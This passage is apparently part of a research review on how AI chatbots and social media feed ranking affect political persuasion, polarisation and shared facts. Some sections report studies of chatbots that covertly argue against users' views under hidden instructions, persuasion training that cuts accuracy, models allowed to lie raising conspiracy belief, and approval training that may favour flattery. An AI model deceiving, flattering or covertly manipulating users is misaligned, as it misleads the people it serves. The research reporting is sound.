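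Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims the models made to people, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the March 2025 version | +3.50 points | −12.5 points |
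| Selecting replies that a trained program predicted would persuade (Llama models) | +2.32 points | −2.2 points |

Asking for more facts also made claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the researchers estimate that a conversation would move opinions by 15.9 points and contain about 22 checkable claims, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

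When the researchers told one model to make things up, it gave more false information but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. More likely, people respond to the number of claims, and a model that produces many claims gets more of them wrong. Training for persuasion, like training for approval, can therefore make a model less accurate without directly rewarding falsehood.

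### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in persuasion experiments talk about politics because researchers pay them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. They built their own service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

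- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot throughout.
- The last used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed support by 21 percentage points and the covert argument by 1 point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

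This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. Other political subjects were even rarer, with abortion making up 0.04% of conversations on the service and immigration 0.3%.

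Rarity doesn't explain everything. The covert instructions raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people the messages actually reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This effect is still about a fifth of that of one open conversation. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained only 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. A few passing sentences may be too weak to change many minds.

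The chatbot itself could persuade people when they discussed the subject it was instructed to promote. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to talk to it about social media, and gave some of them a version with similar instructions to present social media favourably. Those people's opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

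Users with the covert chatbot rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But during the experiment they used it about as much as other users used theirs, so any loss of business would probably have been small or slow to appear.

These results suggest that a company could achieve little by secretly adding one political argument to its chatbot, at least over eight weeks and on this subject. They are weaker evidence about flattery, because Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against people's views, which is more likely to arouse suspicion than agreeing with them. A sycophantic chatbot can also favour the user's opinion on many topics, such as work, health or a quarrel at home. Few people may ask a chatbot about abortion, but nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship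 advice from AI, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite.

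## Field experiments on social media feeds

Social media feeds can show people political posts every day, whereas politics may not come up in a person's chatbot conversations for weeks. Researchers have changed the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook, Instagram and X users for weeks or months, then asked them about their politics. In most of these experiments, they turned off a ranking algorithm or reduced something it promoted, and found little change in people's opinions. In one experiment on X, they also turned an algorithm on, which changed some opinions.

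### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the US presidential election of November 2020. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one, which put the newest posts at the top. The experiment lasted three months and included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

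People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But the share from untrustworthy sources, those that had repeatedly posted misinformation, rose by more than two-thirds. Facebook's algorithm had been showing people more content from like-minded sources while also keeping some misinformation away from them.

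Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over policy issues, or political knowledge.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the worry about filter bubbles more directly. They first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. Complete bubbles were uncommon, but about a fifth of the 231 million users, or roughly 46 million people, got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

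The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants for three months. These posts fell to 36.2% of what those participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, which filled less than half of the freed space, and posts from sources with no clear leaning filled the rest.

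The researchers measured eight political outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. None changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with strong views or poor digital skills, and found none. Participants became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they did see, which partly offset the new ranking's reduction in such posts.

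The lack of effect may be partly because Facebook users see little politics. The typical participant saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but political posts made up only about 7% of the median user's feed. If the removed posts were political at the same rate, participants missed about four political posts a day from their own side. The experiment didn't change what they saw on television, heard from friends or read elsewhere online. Nyhan and colleagues also note that they only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it might have harmed people. Removing some of it after years of use might have a smaller effect than adding it in the first place.

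### The emergency changes

Facebook was changing its algorithm while the researchers were testing it. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, many of them intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while these measures could have had an effect.

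This matters most for the comparison with the chronological feed. Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content, but they had compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily cleaned up. A rough adjustment shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, its level relative to the chronological feed would have been:

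(1 − 0.409) ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.78

The ranked feed would then have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. This suggests that the emergency measures may explain much of the ranked feed's advantage, but probably not all of it. The calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and the drop began only after election day, nearly six weeks into the experiment.

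It is harder to judge how the altered algorithm affected the results on attitudes. If Facebook's normal algorithm is more inflammatory than the one in use that autumn, turning it off in a normal year might do more good. But in the experiment on like-minded sources, both groups' feeds came from the altered algorithm, and changing the mix of sources by a third still did not change opinions.

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and argues that relying on a company's own classifications makes findings hard to replicate. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, reject the charge that such research gave companies control over how variables were coded. As safeguards, the academics published their plans before seeing the data,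 took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda".

### Turning X's algorithm on

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could run an experiment without the company's permission, because X lets users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people.

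About three-quarters of participants had already been using the algorithm. For them, the experiment tested the effect of turning it off, as the Meta experiment had. The others had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also test the effect of turning the algorithm on for some of them.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Turned the algorithm on | Effect of turning it on | Effect of turning it off |
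|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
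| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

These are large effects for seven weeks of scrolling. They come from only about 1,200 people, so their exact sizes are uncertain, and the true effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be from 2 to 13 points. But when the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one measure, the shift of 0.12 standard deviations was unlikely to be due to chance. The group that could turn the algorithm off was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect there.

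#### Why turning it off didn't reverse the effect

The researchers attribute the result to changes in whom people followed. People who turned the algorithm on saw more posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so the activists' posts would still appear after the person turned the algorithm off.

To test this, Gauthier and colleagues looked at the chronological feeds of people who had spent the experiment using the algorithmic feed. These contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. Few people provided this data, but the result is what the explanation predicts.

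If the same thing happens on Facebook, it would help explain Meta's results. By 2020, most participants had used a ranked feed for years. Removing the ranking for three months left them with the friends, pages and groups they had added while using it, and any opinions they had formed. The Meta experiments would then show only that turning the algorithm off has little short-term effect, and it could still have affected participants before the study.

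Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default. The chronological users were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control, that might make these users react more to an algorithm. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Facebook, which would compare new users who are given a ranked feed with new users who never get one.

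#### A push in one direction

X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, from 5.4% to 9.3%, as well as for Republicans and independents, from 52.4% to 54.2%. If it had mainly given users more of what they already believed, it would have shown Democrats fewer conservative posts. The opinions that changed also all moved in the same direction, although most of the change came from Republicans and independents, who were presumably more open to the message.

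The algorithm also showed users much less traditional news. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. This may be the most important result for shared grounds for truth. Newspapers make plenty of mistakes, but people on both sides can check and cite the same report, which is harder to do with an activist's commentary.

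The algorithm also tailored feeds to some extent, promoting activists from the user's own side more strongly than activists from the other side. This fits the claim that engagement ranking shows people material they agree with, but the experiment can't separate the effect of this tailoring from that of the general push towards conservative content.

Turning the algorithm on or off didn't change people's affective polarisation or which party they supported. People can evidently become more conservative about current events without disliking Democrats more. The experiment also covered only X, during one summer about a year before the platform's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. X can change its algorithm at any time.

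### Do people want what engagement ranking gives them?

We can't tell from the ranking formula alone whether engagement favours comforting or infuriating posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for its users with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm chose more angry posts and more posts attacking the other political side, and users said its choices made them feel worse about that side.

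A post that mocks the other side can anger readers while comforting them by confirming what they already think. But users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. It had learned what they reacted to, which differed from what they said they wanted.

The researchers then worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated preferences. People would see less anger and less hostility towards the other side, but a larger share of the posts would come from their own side. Asking people what they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. Developers who train chatbots on ratings also ask people what they like, so this result may be better evidence about the risk of flattery than results on engagement ranking.

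A newer experiment supports the finding about hostility. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a study of Bluesky, a competitor to X, during the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Engagement-based ranking amplified toxic political posts and emotional, moralising posts about rival groups. A fairly simple redesign reduced this amplification without making people enjoy the platform less.

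### Moving hostile posts up or down

To test whether hostile posts change how people feel, researchers have to vary the number of those posts and leave the rest of the feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this without X's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. As people's feeds loaded, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents and moved them up or down. The 1,256 participants used X this way for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign.

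The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people more than 2 points warmer, and seeing more made them more than 2 points colder. The effect was similar for supporters of both parties.

An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain sees this as a direct challenge to the Meta results. The two seem to conflict, since Facebook's chronological feed also cut uncivil content by almost half but didn't reduce affective polarisation. However, that feed also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which could have cancelled out any benefit. Rude language also differs from hostility to democracy or to the other party, and X is a much more political platform than Facebook.

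The experiment on X also measured people's feelings after only ten days. It shows that the posts near the top of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not whether a year of such posts would have a much larger effect or whether people would get used to them.

### What YouTube recommends

YouTube has long had a reputation for gradually leading viewers towards extreme videos. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of its recommendations from what viewers would have looked for anyway.

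Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used bots to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The bots first watched the same videos as real people, so that YouTube would recommend videos as if they had the same tastes. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others watched only what YouTube recommended. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than those that copied real people, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos. Recommendations on the home page changed more slowly.

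*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger audit with less reassuring results. It used 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos that suited an account's politics. This became more pronounced for right-leaning accounts as they followed more recommendations, but the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. Recommendations from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

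Both findings can be true. If a committed partisan would choose nine partisan videos out of ten and YouTube recommends seven, the viewer is in a filter bubble, but the recommendations are less one-sided than the viewer's own choices.

Bots have no opinions to change, so audits that use them can't measure how such recommendations affect people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) put nearly 9,000 people on a video site that looked like YouTube and varied how one-sided its recommendations were. The slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. But each person used the site only briefly. Both audits also cover a period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos, so they can't establish whether YouTube's earlier reputation was deserved.

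### Ranking by approval from both sides

Some researchers want feeds to promote posts that appeal to people with opposing politics, an approach often called bridging-based ranking. One simple version counts how many people on each side approve of a post and uses the lower number as the post's score.

| Post about a new housing law | Liberals who like it | Conservatives who like it | Average | Lower figure |
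|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on conservative landlords | 50% | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| Explanation of who the law affects | 20% | 18% | 19% | 18% |

With these invented figures, a feed that ranks by average approval puts the attack first, while one that ranks by the lower figure puts the explanation first. X lets users write corrections to each other's posts, called Community Notes, and uses a related method to decide which ones to display.

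Bridging reduces the reward for pleasing only one side, but it still ranks posts by approval. If liberals and conservatives share a misconception, a post that repeats it could rank above a correction that annoys them both. Bridging might also give a low rank to a minority's complaint that neither large group wants to hear.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest independent test of alternative feed rankings so far. Its organisers used a browser extension to change the order of posts for desktop users on three platforms at once. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or see one of five alternative rankings for six months during the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations.

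That is a very small effect, close to the limit of what the Meta experiments could have detected. The extension changed only desktop feeds, and many participants presumably kept using their phones too. A company that used a better ranking for everyone, on every device, might get a larger effect. Even so, six months of better feeds had a much smaller effect than ten days of the far more targeted changes to hostile posts appeared to have, although the two studies used different measures.

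### Europe's right to an unprofiled feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Platforms can comply, for example, by offering a chronological feed of accounts the user has chosen or a list of the most popular posts in a country.

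The experiments suggest that the option to switch to a chronological feed will do less for existing users than its supporters hope. Someone who leaves X's algorithm after several years will still follow the accounts it introduced. On Facebook, switching reduced incivility and content from like-minded sources, but increased content from untrustworthy sources. People who want to avoid a slanted feed may therefore also have to review whom they follow.

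The law requires platforms to offer an unprofiled feed but not to make it the default. The option could matter more for people joining a platform for the first time, since the X experiment found its effects in people who were new to the algorithm or returning to it. But new users are likely to accept whatever feed they see first. In the X study, only 24% of users were on the chronological feed, which they had to select themselves.

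### Beliefs about facts

Most of these studies measured opinions and feelings, but the claim that feeds damage shared grounds for truth is largely about facts. For example, a person who starts to rank immigration above healthcare as a priority hasn't made a factual mistake.

The Meta experiments did include some factual questions. In the most direct test, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues cut what people saw from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that nearly 16,000 people took part for three months. Neither their belief in false claims nor their ability to tell true claims from false ones changed, even among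 the people who had been seeing the most misinformation, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

The typical Facebook user saw little misinformation. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw, and the experiment removed about three posts a day out of 250. But 23% of users received nearly 80% of all content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, a group of nearly 6 million people, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

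Rizoiu's main objection is that the researchers could classify a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it at least twice. Misleading posts that nobody flagged counted as trustworthy. For content about COVID vaccines, one estimate put the total impact of unflagged misleading posts at 46 times that of flagged posts. Posts can also mislead by presenting true facts selectively, as a chatbot can, and removing sources known to lie from a feed doesn't stop such posts.

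The experiment also cannot be repeated in the same form in the United States, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025. The researchers warn that exposure to falsehoods could now rise considerably.

Other studies suggest that people learn true things as well as false ones from their feeds. In another of the 2020 experiments, Facebook removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. They saw less from untrustworthy sources but also less political news, and Iyer reports that they ended up knowing less about recent events. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* tested the opposite approach and found that people given an incentive to follow news organisations became better informed and more accurate in their beliefs. Together with the drop in news that Gauthier and colleagues found on X, these results suggest that an algorithm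 could leave people less informed by showing them less news, even if it showed them nothing false.

In observational research, the link between social media use and false beliefs looks weak. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Americans judged a wide range of true and false claims about politics and health. People who used social media more were not substantially better or worse at telling the claims apart. But the study compares different people, so heavy users could have started out better informed and lost some of that advantage.

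### Years of use, and people who never log in

The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. An effect of 0.03 is very small by comparison. However, the Meta experiments changed part of people's feeds and surveyed them within three months, while someone who joined Facebook in 2008 had already used it for twelve years. If small effects added up over the years, social media could have contributed much more to polarisation than these experiments could detect.

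There are good reasons to doubt that social media was the main cause of American polarisation, which was rising long before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries adopted the same platforms without becoming more polarised. This evidence covers dislike of political opponents over several decades, and it doesn't rule out a smaller effect or an effect on what people know.

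Experiments that pay people to leave a platform get closer to measuring its whole effect, because they also remove the accounts people follow. Leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018 reduced a broad measure of political polarisation. However, about half of that reduction came from a question about whether people had seen news that helped them understand each party. Direct measures of dislike did not change significantly. A month away also can't undo opinions formed over ten years.

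All these experiments share a further limit, because they randomise individuals within one society and compare them with each other. Suppose a newspaper notices that angry headlines do well on Facebook and starts writing more of them. People with the ranked feed read those headlines, and so do people with the chronological feed and people who have never had an account. The experiment measures only the difference between the two groups' attitudes, so it misses the influence the newspaper has on both. The same happens if politicians become more aggressive because aggressive posts spread, or if participants' friends tell them what they have seen in their own ranked feeds. To detect such effects, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole towns or countries and compare them with others, and no platform has let them do that.

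## Studies of groups: are common sources and facts being lost?

The evidence about groups is less direct because there are no experiments on whole societies. Some studies cover who chooses which AI system and what different audiences then see. Others have used chatbots to try to bring people closer together.

### Choosing an AI system by party

People with different politics could lose a common source if they used different chatbots. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems, then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid people for accuracy. Overall, 71% returned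 to a model they had preferred before.

The payment gave people a reason to ignore politics and choose the best model, but some Republicans may have sincerely thought Grok was the best. The result therefore doesn't show that people gave up accuracy for comfort.

People may choose a chatbot more for its reputation than for what it says. *AI's Political Architecture*, an article by one of the researchers behind a large study of how Americans perceive political bias in chatbots, reports that people judged Grok's answers the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans may have chosen Grok because they associate it with Elon Musk. Its answers may also have changed, since Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots had moved little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one clear exception.

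### How separate audiences could pull models apart

If companies train each model on its own users' feedback, a model popular with Republicans could become more Republican and attract more of them. Törnberg and colleagues call this a "centrifugal alignment spiral". Three things must happen for the spiral to occur, and the evidence for each is different.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People of different politics choose different models | Observed in the experiment with people |
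| Feedback from different audiences changes the models | Observed in real but small models, using synthetic feedback |
| Those changes affect which model people choose next | Assumed in a simulation, and not yet tested with people |

For the second step, the researchers made pairs of identical copies of three open models. They trained one copy on feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on the reverse. The feedback reflected how real Democrats and Republicans had answered Pew Research Center surveys.

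On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of Mistral chose different answers 12% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 41% for Qwen. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained mostly on Democrats gave more Democratic answers on average. With gentler training, the Mistral and Qwen copies differed on only 3–4% of questions.

This was a deliberately extreme test. If two models were equally popular and the parties were the same size, a 20-point gap in choices would give each model an audience split about 60 to 40, not 90 to 10. The researchers also trained on the 500 most divisive questions they had, while real feedback contains much less politics. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations, and most of it involved practical requests, such as for information or help with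 a document. Those conversations aren't a representative sample of AI use, but they suggest the partisan signal in ordinary feedback is weak.

The third step exists only in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models, with political positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Users tend to choose the model closest to their own views, and each model then moves according to this rule:

new position = old position + 0.05 × (average feedback from its users − old position) − 0.01 × old position

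The last term pulls every model towards the centre. A model at 0.10 whose users average 0.30 would move to 0.109, and it would settle at 0.25 if its audience never changed. But as the models move apart, their audiences become more one-sided, which can push the models further apart.

A simplified calculation from these equations shows when that happens. Suppose there are two models at −*z* and *z*, and two equal groups of users at −0.4 and 0.4. If *α* measures how strongly users respond to political fit, the right-hand model's audience will average about 0.4 × *α* × *z* when *z* is small. The model moves outwards only if:

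0.05 × (0.4*αz* − *z*) > 0.01*z*

This requires *α* to be greater than 3. Törnberg and colleagues calculate that the 19.9-point gap in the experiment implies an *α* of about 4 if people were reacting to a very slight political difference between the models, but only about 2 if they saw a difference twice as large. The experiment's results are therefore compatible with either a spiral or no spiral. The main simulation used an *α* of 4, and the models moved apart.

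Companies could also prevent the spiral by pooling feedback. In a small test with one run per condition, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population cut disagreement between two copies from 31.9% to 3.8%. But a company whose users mostly support one party would need feedback from elsewhere, and somebody would have to decide whose preferences count.

### Fact-checkers from the user's own side

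People might choose a chatbot that shares their views and still learn the truth from it. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots with GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. They also told each chatbot to reflect the ideology of its sources.

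Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. In the second, 293 people picked one of the two. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one.

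The choice of chatbot modestly affected how accurate the answers people got were. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines, compared with 80–86% for the right-leaning one. For false headlines, the figures were 90–91% and 85–91%. When the chatbots were right, people's trust moved in the right direction whether or not they had chosen the chatbot.

| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust when people used both | Change when people chose one |
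|---|---|---|
| True, and labelled true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and labelled false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A chatbot's politics mattered mainly when it confirmed a true headline that favoured the other side. In that case, people's trust rose less if they saw the chatbot as politically distant from them.

These chatbots agreed on most facts partly because the researchers designed them to. Both had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes or Reuters where possible, so users with opposite politics still relied on some of the same sources. A chatbot built by a partisan company might not cite those sources.

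In the second experiment, liberals and conservatives began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. Trust rose in both groups after chatbots correctly confirmed the headlines, but, less reassuringly, liberals ended up trusting them slightly more than conservatives did. The researchers didn't design the experiment to show whether choosing a chatbot caused that gap.

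### Breaking expectations about the other party

People also need to know what their opponents accept, and a chatbot can change their beliefs about that without changing their own opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with a chatbot. It spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with them.

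The researchers compared the other conversations with those in which a chatbot from the person's own party agreed with them, the condition closest to a congenial chatbot. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced people's affective polarisation by 5.3 points, or about 11% of its starting level, mostly by making them feel warmer towards that party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, it fell by 3.1 points, mostly because they felt colder towards their own party.

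Talking to an opponent who agreed with them also shrank the gap people perceived between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points, but the researchers didn't test whether people's perceptions became more accurate. A chatbot that plays an unusually agreeable Republican could lead a Democrat to underestimate a real disagreement.

At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared, though people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as 3.9 points further from their views. People also found the conversations that broke their expectations less satisfying, so training a chatbot on approval could teach it to avoid them. Since every participant talked to a partisan chatbot, the experiment can't show whether talking to an agreeing ally polarises people more than having no conversation.

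### The sources and facts people still share

People with different politics still have many sources in common, both among the news sites they visit and in their Facebook feeds.

He and colleagues measured how much 705 people trusted news headlines before using a chatbot. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their trust of false headlines or of true ones from Reuters and the Associated Press. Conservatives were more doubtful of true headlines that fact-checkers had needed to confirm. In this sample, disagreement was therefore greatest over claims that were already in dispute.

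A study of a single moment can't show whether common sources are being lost over time. Americans' trust in the news media has fallen since the 1970s, and much further among Republicans than Democrats. That is a serious loss of common sources, but it began long before social media. Partisan radio and cable television also grew during those decades and shaped their audiences' tastes, which social media feeds later learned from. Researchers therefore can't attribute the whole decline to algorithms, or easily separate the part algorithms played from the effects of other changes.

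Agreement on facts is even harder to track over time, because the facts in dispute change. A 2005 survey could not have included questions about COVID vaccines. Some people may also give the answer that favours their party even when they know it is wrong, so a widening gap between the parties' answers could partly reflect stronger party loyalty.

The first direct evidence on how a chatbot's memory affects the sources it cites suggests that the effect is small. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models with different stored facts about the user. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the political balance of the first three sources moved to the right, by as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. Analysed individually, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a statistically significant shift. When the memory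 identified the user as a Democrat, the shift to the left was smaller and not statistically significant compared with having no memory. However, two users could have few sources in common even if the overall political balance of their sources was the same.

Reference works have begun to divide too. xAI presents Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's biography read as if written by a more conservative author than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had biographies that seemed to be by more conservative authors, but this relationship was about twice as strong on Grokipedia.

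This measures the slant of the writing, so the two biographies might still give the same facts. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared sourcing and found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and UK Parliament tended to cite a lower share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's, and a higher share of low-quality ones.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Knowing what someone believes can also help a chatbot correct them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo received each description and, in the treatment group, tried to persuade the person that the theory was false. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed something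 else.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group on a 100-point scale, and 27.4% of the treated believers ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Two months later, belief had not significantly rebounded. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who considered the theory very important to their worldview.

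The chatbot used personal information to choose which evidence to discuss, but its conclusion was the same for everyone. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared this approach with a fixed list of information. A conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list did for theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and by 6.5 points more for theories about the killing of Charlie Kirk.

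The same ability can spread falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people reported more trust in AI after a model had argued for the theory. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so. Later corrections reversed the damage.

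These experiments show that a chatbot can restore agreement on facts when its developer or a researcher tells it to, but not that an ordinary chatbot will challenge a believer who hasn't asked for a debate.

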